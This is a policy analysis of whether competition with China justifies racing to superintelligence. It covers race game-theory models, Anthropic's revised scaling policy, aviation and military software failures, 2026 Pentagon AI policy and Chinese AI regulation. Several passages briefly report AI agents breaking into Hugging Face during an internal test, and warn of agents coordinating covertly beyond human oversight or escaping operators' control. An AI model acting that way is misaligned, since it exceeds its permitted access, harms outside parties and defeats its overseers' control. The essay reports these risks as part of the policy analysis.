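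Abraham and colleagues also consider a race of many rounds in which the countries earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Restraint can then be stable even in the prisoner's dilemma, provided that careful development earns more per round than accelerating alone would. With the payoffs in the first table, it needs to earn at least 0.11 more if the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, and at least 1 more if the chance is 50%. So restraint is easier to sustain while both countries think AGI is some way off.

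### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024, a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for such a race are also reasons to avoid it. The paper is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. It adopts two assumptions from supporters of a race without defending them. The first is that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival.

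On these assumptions, an American project could start a war. If ASI could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this danger, and each undermines the case for the project. China might not understand what ASI could do, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide its progress, but China could monitor data centres and energy use. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave either side time for safety. China could also keep up by stealing the results, and if it couldn't steal them, it would have more reason to attack.

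If ASI were powerful enough to defeat the armies of great powers, losing control of it would also be more dangerous, because it could destroy the country that built it. ASI would probably give a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, since rivals would otherwise catch up or intervene. Such fast improvement would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

Even if the project succeeded, the few people who controlled the ASI would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman doubt that liberal democracy would survive this, especially if the government had built the system quickly and in secret.

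Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is more than one in nine, or about 11%. This is why they think that verification far from perfect could be enough. But the payoffs are invented, and if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a country would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back.

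The argument works best against people who believe that "whoever wins AI wins". It is much weaker if ASI gives a large but not decisive advantage, because the danger of war is then smaller too. A lead that brought profits and better weapons might still be worth racing for, without being frightening enough to make countries stop. Katzke and Futerman accept that most American policymakers want a general technological lead, but say that getting one doesn't require a race to ASI. Their warning about democracy also gives Beijing less reason to hold back than Washington, since Xi Jinping already holds extremely concentrated power.

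### A pause out of self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that a country might pause work on superintelligence for selfish reasons. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

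Two countries each choose to race or to pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing country wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if a pausing country wins. The winner's advantage, W, ranges from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −H, and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing when W = 1.

Racing improves a country's odds by a factor of exp(B), where B = 0.15/σ and σ is the uncertainty about what building ASI requires. At σ = 0.1, a country that races alone against an equal rival wins 82% of the time. If L is a country's chance of losing when both make the same choice, it prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

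H > (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−B)) × L − 1.

It prefers to pause even against a racing rival when

H > (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(B) − 1) × L − 1.

The table gives the values of H above which a country pauses. Except where stated, W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Evenly matched, W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
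| Evenly matched, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | At any H | 1.4 |
| Follower with a 12% chance of winning | 3.6 | 16.4 |

For evenly matched countries, the game is a trust dilemma when H is between 1.6 and 8.9. Below that range both race, and above it both pause whatever the other does. At an H of 1.6, the drop from defeat to catastrophe is 1.6 times the drop from victory to defeat, which is a low threshold if the catastrophe is human extinction. In the table's case of a large gap between the countries, when H is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses while the follower keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

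The case for pausing unconditionally depends on the doubtful assumption that a country that pauses can still win the race. In the model, it wins 18% of the time against an equal rival that races, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. This "pause" resembles careful development more than the moratorium the paper advocates. If a country that paused could never win, pausing unilaterally would leave the full 15% risk in place and give up any chance of winning, so no value of H could justify it. The finding that a country might pause if its rival does is more robust. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, similarly finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

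Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments founded from 2023. Most of this evidence predates the Trump administration's *Winning the Race* plan, and little of it concerns how Chinese leaders see the danger.

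### When racing becomes the best response again

The most serious reply to these arguments is that, even if the mathematics is correct, each government acts on the payoffs it believes it faces. Trump, for example, called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" in September 2026. Suppose the American government believes it faces the payoffs in the first RAND table, where the danger is small, and the Chinese government believes it faces those in the second, where the danger is large. The United States then accelerates whatever China does. China can predict this, so it accelerates too, despite its greater fear. Both governments have to take the danger seriously before either can rely on the other's restraint.

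Small differences in how countries estimate risk can change whether they race. In the moratorium model, if evenly matched countries thought racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, but still gained as much speed from it, the H needed for a mutual pause would rise from 1.6 to 6.8. Katzke and Futerman describe a country that would race despite a real fear of extinction. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI, but a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, building the ASI looks safer.

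Governments may also misjudge who is ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Each side could believe it would win a confrontation, or fear that the other was about to overtake it. In the moratorium model, a country that wrongly thinks it is well behind must fear catastrophe much more before it will pause. Overestimating China can therefore make the US more willing to race than it would be with better measurements.

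This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance makes a race safer, but the teams in their model know they are ignorant, and none can start a war. Real governments can be confident and wrong. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a country quick to use force in a crisis.

In a trust dilemma, a country that expects its rival to cheat by racing in secret should race too, because the worst outcome is to be the only one holding back. Whether a race makes it rational to cut safety therefore depends largely on how well each country could check the other's conduct.

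The reply is limited, however, because whether it is rational to match a reckless rival depends on how much danger the second racer adds. In the RAND tables, one accelerating country creates all the danger, so restraint by the other does not reduce it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might create more danger than one. Suppose the shared cost in the second table rose from 4 to 8 when both accelerated. Each country would then get −2, while a careful country facing an accelerating one would still get 0. Being careful would be the best choice for the US whatever China did.

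### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic's safety policy shows how a real competitor has dealt with this problem. The original 2023 version committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer commits the company to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

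One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's argument that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

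This reasoning fits a trust dilemma, in which holding back alone is the worst outcome. It also matches Armstrong and colleagues' result that a leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger. But a promise that depends on a lead gives rivals little reason to hold back. If Anthropic promised to pause whenever its rivals did, they could get it to pause by pausing themselves. If the pause instead depends on Anthropic's lead, a rival can end it by catching up. If evenly matched companies all made their pauses depend on having a lead, none of them would ever have to pause, even though the model predicts the least caution in close races.

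Anthropic still showed some restraint after the change, suspending its riskier training tasks for several weeks that August. Commercial pressure may also have influenced the new policy, so it is not a pure test of the theory.

This policy concerns Anthropic's competition with other companies, so it is limited evidence about competition with China. A national rule could bind every American company at once, but no authority can bind both the United States and China. The consequences of falling behind also differ, because a company that trails by six months may lose its customers and investors, while a country would still have its economy, its allies and its nuclear weapons.

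## Do strict reliability requirements help or hurt a competitor?

Some products cannot be sold until the maker has shown that they work, because buyers or regulators insist on it. Precautions can help a developer sell these products, but most models of an AI race leave out this benefit and treat precautions only as a delay. The more uses of AI belong in this group, the less the China objection applies to redirecting.

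### Aviation's slow race to the top

Aircraft makers and airlines compete hard, earn thin margins and could save money by automating carelessly. Will Hunt, who argued in 2020 that good standards would speed up the adoption of AI, interviewed people in the industry to find out whether competition was eroding safety. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, reports that Hunt found little evidence of this and some preliminary evidence of a gentle race to the top. Companies used automation for predictive maintenance, route planning and decision support, but did not give it full control of a flight. Military aviation seemed even more cautious.

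Certification explains much of this. An airliner can't carry passengers without a certificate, so a manufacturer that skips the safety evidence can't sell its planes. After a crash, the maker faces fines and loses contracts and reputation. A crash also frightens travellers away from the whole industry, which is why rivals avoid boasting about safety. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, airlines protested and Airbus retracted it. Regulators in different countries also rely on one another's approvals, so a company that meets a high standard once can sell widely. Hunt wanted these regulators to develop shared standards for AI too.

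Airlines also share information about safety problems. According to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025), anyone who works in the aviation system can report a problem anonymously and without punishment, and analysts search the combined reports for warning signs. The university puts a passenger's risk of dying aboard an American airline at less than one in 98 million.

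Hunt's findings are encouraging but limited. His interviewees had reason to describe their own industry as careful, and he spoke to them before large language models came into wide use. Companies also gave up little by holding back. No regulator at the time had an established way to certify a neural network for flight control, so rushing would not have got a product into the air any sooner. Long certification still delayed the return on investment, which Gupta lists among the reasons automation spread slowly.

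Regulators have since cautiously started to fill the gap. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA favoured introducing AI incrementally and gaining experience in lower-risk uses first, much as Hunt had recommended. In November 2025 the European Union's aviation regulator opened a consultation on detailed guidance for trustworthy AI, which covers only systems that assist people or work alongside them.

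### The 737 MAX

Boeing operated under all the incentives Hunt described, and they did not prevent the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. The software at fault did not use AI. In 2020 the House transportation committee found that Boeing had been under heavy pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo and had concealed crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. The FAA had also delegated part of its oversight to Boeing employees.

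Boeing was punished severely. American regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months, and the company paid large fines and compensation and lost orders. China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did, which hurt the standing of an agency whose judgement other regulators had usually followed. But all of this came after the deaths, whereas Boeing's managers had felt pressure from Airbus throughout the design of the aircraft.

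The MAX therefore counts against the idea that fear of accidents is enough. Strict requirements reward careful companies only if someone independent checks compliance. The voluntary accord that American AI companies signed in September 2026 is weak on this point, since it names no common auditor.

### Software failures in the armed forces

A weapon that arrives late can lead to as many deaths as one that fails, so armed forces can't simply copy airlines. Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that the way the Pentagon buys software has contributed to accidents. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials settle the requirements first, and contractors then design, build and test the system in sequence. Its operators often get a say only near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive.

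| Case | What happened | Problem in development |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | The crew shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after reporting that it was descending. It was climbing. | An engineer had pressed for a display of how fast altitude was changing. Without it, operators had to work this out themselves in combat. |
| Patriot battery, Gulf War | A timing error stopped the battery from intercepting a missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. | Specialists knew of the error and had written a fix, but doubted that anyone would run the computer so long without restarting it. |
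| Patriot batteries, Iraq, 2003 | Three of the system's 12 engagements involved friendly aircraft, and three airmen died. | Training exercises had already shown that the system was bad at telling friend from foe. |
| USS John S. McCain, 2017 | The destroyer hit an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. | Designers replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting the Navy's own experts on how people use machines. |

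Software can pass every written test and still be dangerous to use. The Navy's report on the McCain noted that the software had worked flawlessly, and blamed the crew. Ding therefore rejects the view of some Pentagon project managers that strict requirements set at the start make a system safer. He would let operators try early versions so they can find problems while designers can still fix them.

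His example of this approach is the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, in which the military directed 2,627 flights. The Air Force's own software team had built the software in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overwhelmed it, the team used reports from the operations centre to repair it within 12 hours.

Four accidents and one success are a small sample, all of it American. Ding selected cases in which an accident had happened, so they can't show how often waterfall projects fail compared with other projects. He accepts that the evidence for the Kabul software comes from only one mission, and that continuous updating may be wrong for nuclear command and control.

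His evidence still helps to distinguish strict specifications from strict testing. A rigid specification can slow a project down and leave it unsafe, so dropping it may make a competitor both faster and safer. Dropping the tests would be a mistake, because the armed forces had good warning of several of these faults. In an earlier round of Patriot development, auditors found that the Army had thought it necessary to go ahead with production even though tests had identified major problems.

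### Rivalry and the level of acceptable risk

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that talk of an AI arms race with China is lowering the safety standard people accept for military AI. They point out that engineers developed modern risk analysis during an earlier arms race. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He thought experts should calculate risks and a democratic society should decide which ones to accept.

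AI companies, by contrast, largely choose their own limits. One example in the paper is the safety case, which in engineering is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Some AI developers use the term for arguments that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or saying how unlikely it must be. They also rely on general tests of a model's abilities. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this to certifying a "generic" vehicle without knowing whether it will drive or fly.

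Engineers often express the required reliability of a protective system as one of four safety integrity levels:

| Level | Probability of failure each time the system is needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

A system that works 99.5% of the time sounds impressive, but it reaches only level 2.

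The paper also warns that commercial models give attackers new ways into military networks, such as tampered training data. Hasty adoption could then weaken the United States against China, the outcome it is supposed to prevent. According to the paper, the Navy's chief information officer had advised against using commercial models in operations because of their security flaws.

The paper shows that the language of safety has changed, but it doesn't measure whether any weapons programme has accepted a higher failure rate as a result. It also treats the fear that AI will act against its operators as speculative, a view that became harder to defend after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its main criticism gained support a few months after publication, when the Pentagon announced a policy that openly puts speed ahead of some kinds of safety.

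### The Pentagon's policy in 2026

In a January strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, told its staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Later documents were more balanced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) made assurance one of four principles for military and intelligence AI. Two more documents followed in September: an instruction on software (MeriTalk, *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*; ExecutiveGov, *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*) and a memo on defences against drones (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*).

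| Date in 2026 | Document | Provisions for speed | Provisions for reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | AI strategy | Deploy new commercial models within 30 days of public release. Treat slow testing and certification as "blockers". | Measure how much AI helps with missions. |
| 5 June | Presidential memorandum | Remove unnecessary barriers to deployment. | Draw up standard testing methods within 120 days. Give priority to research on reliability and control. |
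| 8 September | Software instruction | Use AI to write and modernise software. | Treat AI-written code as unverified. Have a person approve its changes to safety-critical functions. |
| 28 September | Counter-drone memo | Weigh the risk of delay. Don't repeat a safety review unless something important has changed. | Give interim approval only when tests point to low or manageable risk. |

The January strategy also created a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. In a speech that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department would treat barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

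Officials give several reasons for the hurry. The strategy describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future, in which the side that learns faster wins. It also argues that troops should not have to use months-old commercial models, because the models improve so quickly. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano recount that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, says the department has historically used too little AI. The June memorandum blames earlier administrations for needless bureaucracy and states, without offering evidence, that competitors are deploying autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight.

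These reasons are most convincing for drone defence. A base under attack may be better off with an imperfect defence now than with a thoroughly tested one next year. Repeating another service's review of the same equipment doesn't make anyone safer. The September memo also says that delivering a system doesn't count as success until operators can use it lawfully and safely.

The January strategy is harder to defend because it applies the same judgement to every use, from office work to helping commanders choose targets. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the department now measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability. This criticism is slightly unfair because the strategy also calls for measures of mission impact, but the strategy sets no limit on errors.

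The 30-day target is hard to reconcile with high assurance, as a rough calculation shows. If a system passes n independent and realistic trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a system reaches level 4 would therefore take around 30,000 trials without a failure, or 1,000 a day for 30 days. Testers would have to start again with each replacement, because a new model can fail in new ways. Simulations can run that fast, but how far testers can trust the results depends on how closely the simulations resemble combat. Trials at sea can be unrealistic too. In those the Aegis system on the Vincennes had gone through, crews could guess where and when the threats would appear.

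The Pentagon can still use new models quickly for drafting documents or planning maintenance. For weapons, it could let a new model advise people while a simpler system, which stays the same long enough to be tested, controls what the weapon can do.

The software instruction fits Ding's recommendations well, because it calls for continuous feedback and planning tests early in development. But Ding is sceptical of such promises. He notes that the department has praised flexible development more often than it has practised it, and usually to save time rather than improve safety.

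Evidence on actual practice is thin but not reassuring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the answers:

- Six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations.
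- Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

Most of the teams had at least begun to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are also too few to represent 300. But the office that teaches staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

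Few outsiders can insist on stricter requirements. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the June memorandum makes commanders accountable for AI and gives external regulators no role. The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that this clause followed a dispute with Anthropic, which had asked for assurances that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Some commanders are cautious themselves. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said that troops "have to be very careful" about bringing AI into the use of lethal force.

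The stakes are rising as the Pentagon expands its use of autonomous weapons. In September Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for organising it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2 December 2026).

### Does assurance win customers?

In *Assuring Intelligence*, Vinh Nguyen, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts that the first country to build trusted ways of checking AI will set global standards, charge higher prices and supply its allies. He expects Chinese AI to sell where price matters most, and independently tested systems to command a premium in health care, finance, infrastructure and government. China requires companies to get official approval for their models, but he thinks foreign buyers can't justify a purchase with a certificate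 that their own regulators and boards don't recognise.

One of Nguyen's examples is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that manages email and calendars. It spread rapidly in January 2026, but within days researchers found critical flaws in it and more than 230 malicious add-ons in its official registry. Many businesses have since banned it. Nguyen infers that untested systems can grow quickly, but only up to a point. He also notes that American airlines once opposed the reporting rules that later helped them win passengers' trust.

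Chinese open models are a good test of this theory because they have spread widely without independent assurance. Their popularity on OpenRouter, whose users care a great deal about price, fits the first half of Nguyen's prediction. But it is little evidence for or against the second half, because it doesn't show whether hospitals or banks are buying the products that developers build with these models.

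China's leading AI companies earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic, which seems to support Nguyen, but American models are also more capable, and Chinese companies give many of their models away. An American assurance system can't explain the difference, because the US doesn't yet have one. As Nguyen points out, no federal body tracks AI failures across industries, and independent researchers built the database that recorded more than 360 incidents in 2025.

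Open models also create a problem that aviation never had. A company can download a Chinese model, run it on American servers and pay an independent laboratory to test the finished product. If it passes, the assurance system will have helped sell a Chinese model. American developers would benefit more if the tests exposed weaknesses in their rivals' models, as the US government's test of DeepSeek's safeguards did.

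Assurance therefore seems to be a condition of entry to some valuable markets, and a country whose certifications are respected has an advantage there. Nguyen's larger claim, that assurance would decide whose technology the world uses, rests mostly on the comparison with aircraft. Regulators have much less control over an AI model that anyone can download than over an uncertified airliner, which they can turn away at the border.

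The benefit is more direct among military allies. One of the aircraft that American Patriot missile batteries shot down in 2003 was British, and pilots were already afraid to fly where the batteries were operating. Allies who fight alongside American systems have good reason to ask for evidence that those systems work.

### Who bears the cost of failure

Suppose that an AI system brings its owner a benefit b each time it works and causes harm h each time it fails. If p is the probability that it works, using it does more good than harm only when

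p > h / (h + b).

If a failure does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, a system has to work more than 99% of the time to do more good than harm. An owner who bears all the harm will want that level of reliability even if no law requires it, but one who bears only a share *a* of the harm will accept less. The threshold falls to *ah* / (*ah* + *b*), where *h* is the harm from a failure and *b* is the benefit from a success.

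| Share of the harm that the owner bears | Reliability at which the owner gains from using the system |
|---|---|
| All of it | 99% |
| A tenth | 91% |
| A hundredth | 50% |

An airline comes close to the first row, because a crash destroys its aircraft and drives away its passengers. An army whose air defences shoot down its own pilots comes close too. A rival that skips the reliability work here ends up with equipment it can't trust, so the China objection is weak. The owner may still misjudge the danger, as Boeing did, which is one reason to have outside checks.

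But military systems don't always belong in the first row. The Vincennes killed 290 civilians aboard an Iranian airliner. A government that counts only its own losses will accept a targeting system that is too unreliable for the people near the target. This is a reason to limit such weapons by law, even where the limits bring no competitive advantage.

Frontier development is closer to the case in the last row. A company that releases a powerful model early collects the revenue, while the harm from a cyberattack, an engineered disease or a loss of control would fall mostly on other people. In July 2026, the first victim of OpenAI's agents was another company, Hugging Face. Customers will press developers to fix mistakes that hurt them, such as invented facts or faulty code. They have much less reason to pay for protecting strangers, so competition alone is unlikely to produce that protection.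 Rules or liability would have to supply the incentive, and the China objection is that such measures would shrink the US lead.

### Funding the missing research

Jam Kraprayoon, in a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, also expects companies to fix the failures that cost them money and to neglect the rest. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, proposes that the government fund three areas of research:

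- understanding and testing the unexpected abilities and behaviour of large models;
- protecting chips, data centres and trained models against theft and tampering;
- making AI agents safe when many of them interact, including ways to detect harmful cooperation among them.

The third area covers failures like the Hugging Face attack. In June 2025, a year before that attack, Kraprayoon warned that agents could coordinate covertly beyond human oversight. He doubted that companies would deal with such failures on their own, because it is unclear who would be liable for them.

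The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Science Foundation would lead a consortium in which companies contribute models and computing power. In return, the companies would get early access to the results and help with problems that keep them out of regulated industries. A fellowship would support young researchers and recruit others to hand out small grants quickly. Kraprayoon estimates that the fellowship and its grants would cost about $40 million a year, and suggests that agencies could begin with a pilot of $5 million to $10 million. They could also move 5% to 10% of their existing AI research funds to this work.

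Nguyen proposes an extra $50 million to $100 million a year for independent evaluation of AI in defence, health care and critical services. He also wants a voluntary national register of AI failures, modelled on the one in aviation and kept separate from the agencies that punish companies.

Together the fellowship and the evaluations would cost at most $140 million a year, or about 0.05% of private investment in American AI in 2025. That is too little to noticeably slow frontier development. The June memorandum already directs national-security agencies to prioritize research on reliability and control, but it specifies no amount of money and makes parts of the work depend on funding from Congress.

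Chinese developers would get some of the benefit, because they read published American research. Better methods of protecting trained models should stay secret where possible, because they help preserve the American lead. But sharing methods that stop agents from escaping their operators' control is an advantage, since an accident in a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans too.

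## What does China want from AI, and how does it control the risks?

Judging by what it has published and paid for, China's government isn't racing to build superintelligence, although some Chinese companies do hope to build superhuman AI. China also has binding rules on AI, but they deal mainly with how AI affects the people who use it, and much less with catastrophic risk. Opponents of slowing often say that China is racing to build superintelligence and has no guardrails. If both claims were true, China would be very unlikely to match American restraint, which would support premise 3 of the China objection.

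### What the government wants

China's main national plan for AI, the AI Plus initiative, aims to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. The State Council, the country's cabinet, issued it in August 2025. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, reports a target of 70% penetration within two years. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems.

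China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Americans who believe the US is in an AI race with China tend to treat AI more like a nuclear weapon. The comparisons lead to different strategies, because being first matters a great deal with a decisive weapon, while a country benefits from electricity by using it widely.

China's spending fits the electricity comparison better. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that they saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. They added that most influential policy advisers in China doubted that AGI was imminent. Transformer points out that the government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require. Zhipu had raised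 about $2 billion before and through its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

In *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview from The Cognitive Revolution, the host adds that China refused to buy Nvidia's H20 chips after the Trump administration made them available. This is weaker evidence, because Beijing also wants customers for its own chipmakers, and Chinese companies have bought, rented and smuggled other American chips.

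China's aims may partly reflect its shortage of chips, and its leaders might set different goals if advanced chips became plentiful. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry and plenty of industrial data.

### Where the story of a race comes from

Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. Transformer's article draws on a paper he wrote with three others. One of them wrote the article and another edits Transformer, so the article doesn't independently confirm the paper, but its examples are specific:

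- In 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI should get billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.
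- In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that SB 1047, a Californian bill on safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal.

Some of these people probably believed what they said, and a claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. The origin of the story therefore doesn't show whether China is racing, but it is a good reason to check American companies' claims about China against Chinese documents and spending.

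Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the first line of the American AI Action Plan, which describes a race for "global dominance", had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

### Chinese plans for general and superhuman AI

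The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025 and called artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Official language has also moved slightly in this direction. China's Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

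The Chinese term for AGI translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so it can refer to any system that is useful in many industries, not only one that matches humans at nearly everything. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Their view favours work on robots over ever larger language models.

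China does want to lead in AI more broadly. According to China Media Project, a 2017 State Council plan named international status as the main benefit of AI, ahead of security and economic growth. In 2018 Xi Jinping called AI a "strategic lever" with a "lead goose effect", a reference to the goose that leads a flock.

The public evidence therefore suggests that the Chinese government isn't leading a race to superintelligence, but this gives only limited support to the case for slowing down. Chinese companies compete with one another and would probably keep improving their models if American companies stopped, whatever Beijing thinks of superintelligence. Chinese leaders could also change their minds once they saw what more powerful American systems could do. On the other hand, a government that doesn't expect a decisive advantage from building superintelligence first gives up less by agreeing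 to limits on it.

### What Chinese law requires

China's main binding AI rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. Before a company offers the Chinese public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people, it must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The technical standard for this assessment lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

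The Cognitive Revolution's host considers China's testing requirements for consumer products stronger than any American requirement, though roughly equal to what the leading American companies do voluntarily. Other Chinese measures differ in legal force and subject:

| Measure | Status | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI (2023) | Binding | Assessment and registration before public release |
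| Labelling rules (2025) | Binding | Marking AI-generated text, images, sound and video |
| Rules on humanlike AI (2026) | Binding | Emotional dependence, self-harm and the protection of children |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised 2025) | Advisory | A wide range of risks, including loss of control |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025) | Voluntary | Severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models |

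The rules on humanlike AI cover services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. A draft published in December 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, required providers to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and to have a person take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. These rules address a real danger to users, but they would not stop an AI agent from breaking into another company's servers.

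The documents that address catastrophic risk most directly have the least legal force. The revised national framework lists loss of human control and help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons among its risks, but carries no penalties of its own. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework and used it to assess more than 20 models in seven areas of risk. Concordia also helps draft national standards and advises AI companies. Its head, Brian Tse, who is the podcast's guest, therefore knows the system well but has an interest in its reputation.

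In 2025, China still had no general AI law, though the State Council had been working on one since 2023. The Interim Measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The Measures would not have covered a similar test in China, although laws against hacking would have applied to the attack. California's SB 53 addresses such dangers more directly through its rules on safety policies and incident reports.

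### Political control and protection against catastrophe

The same techniques can serve both political control and safety. A company that trains its model to avoid forbidden political subjects can use similar training and filters to stop it from explaining how to make a weapon. But success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other, and companies have the most reason to work on what regulators check.

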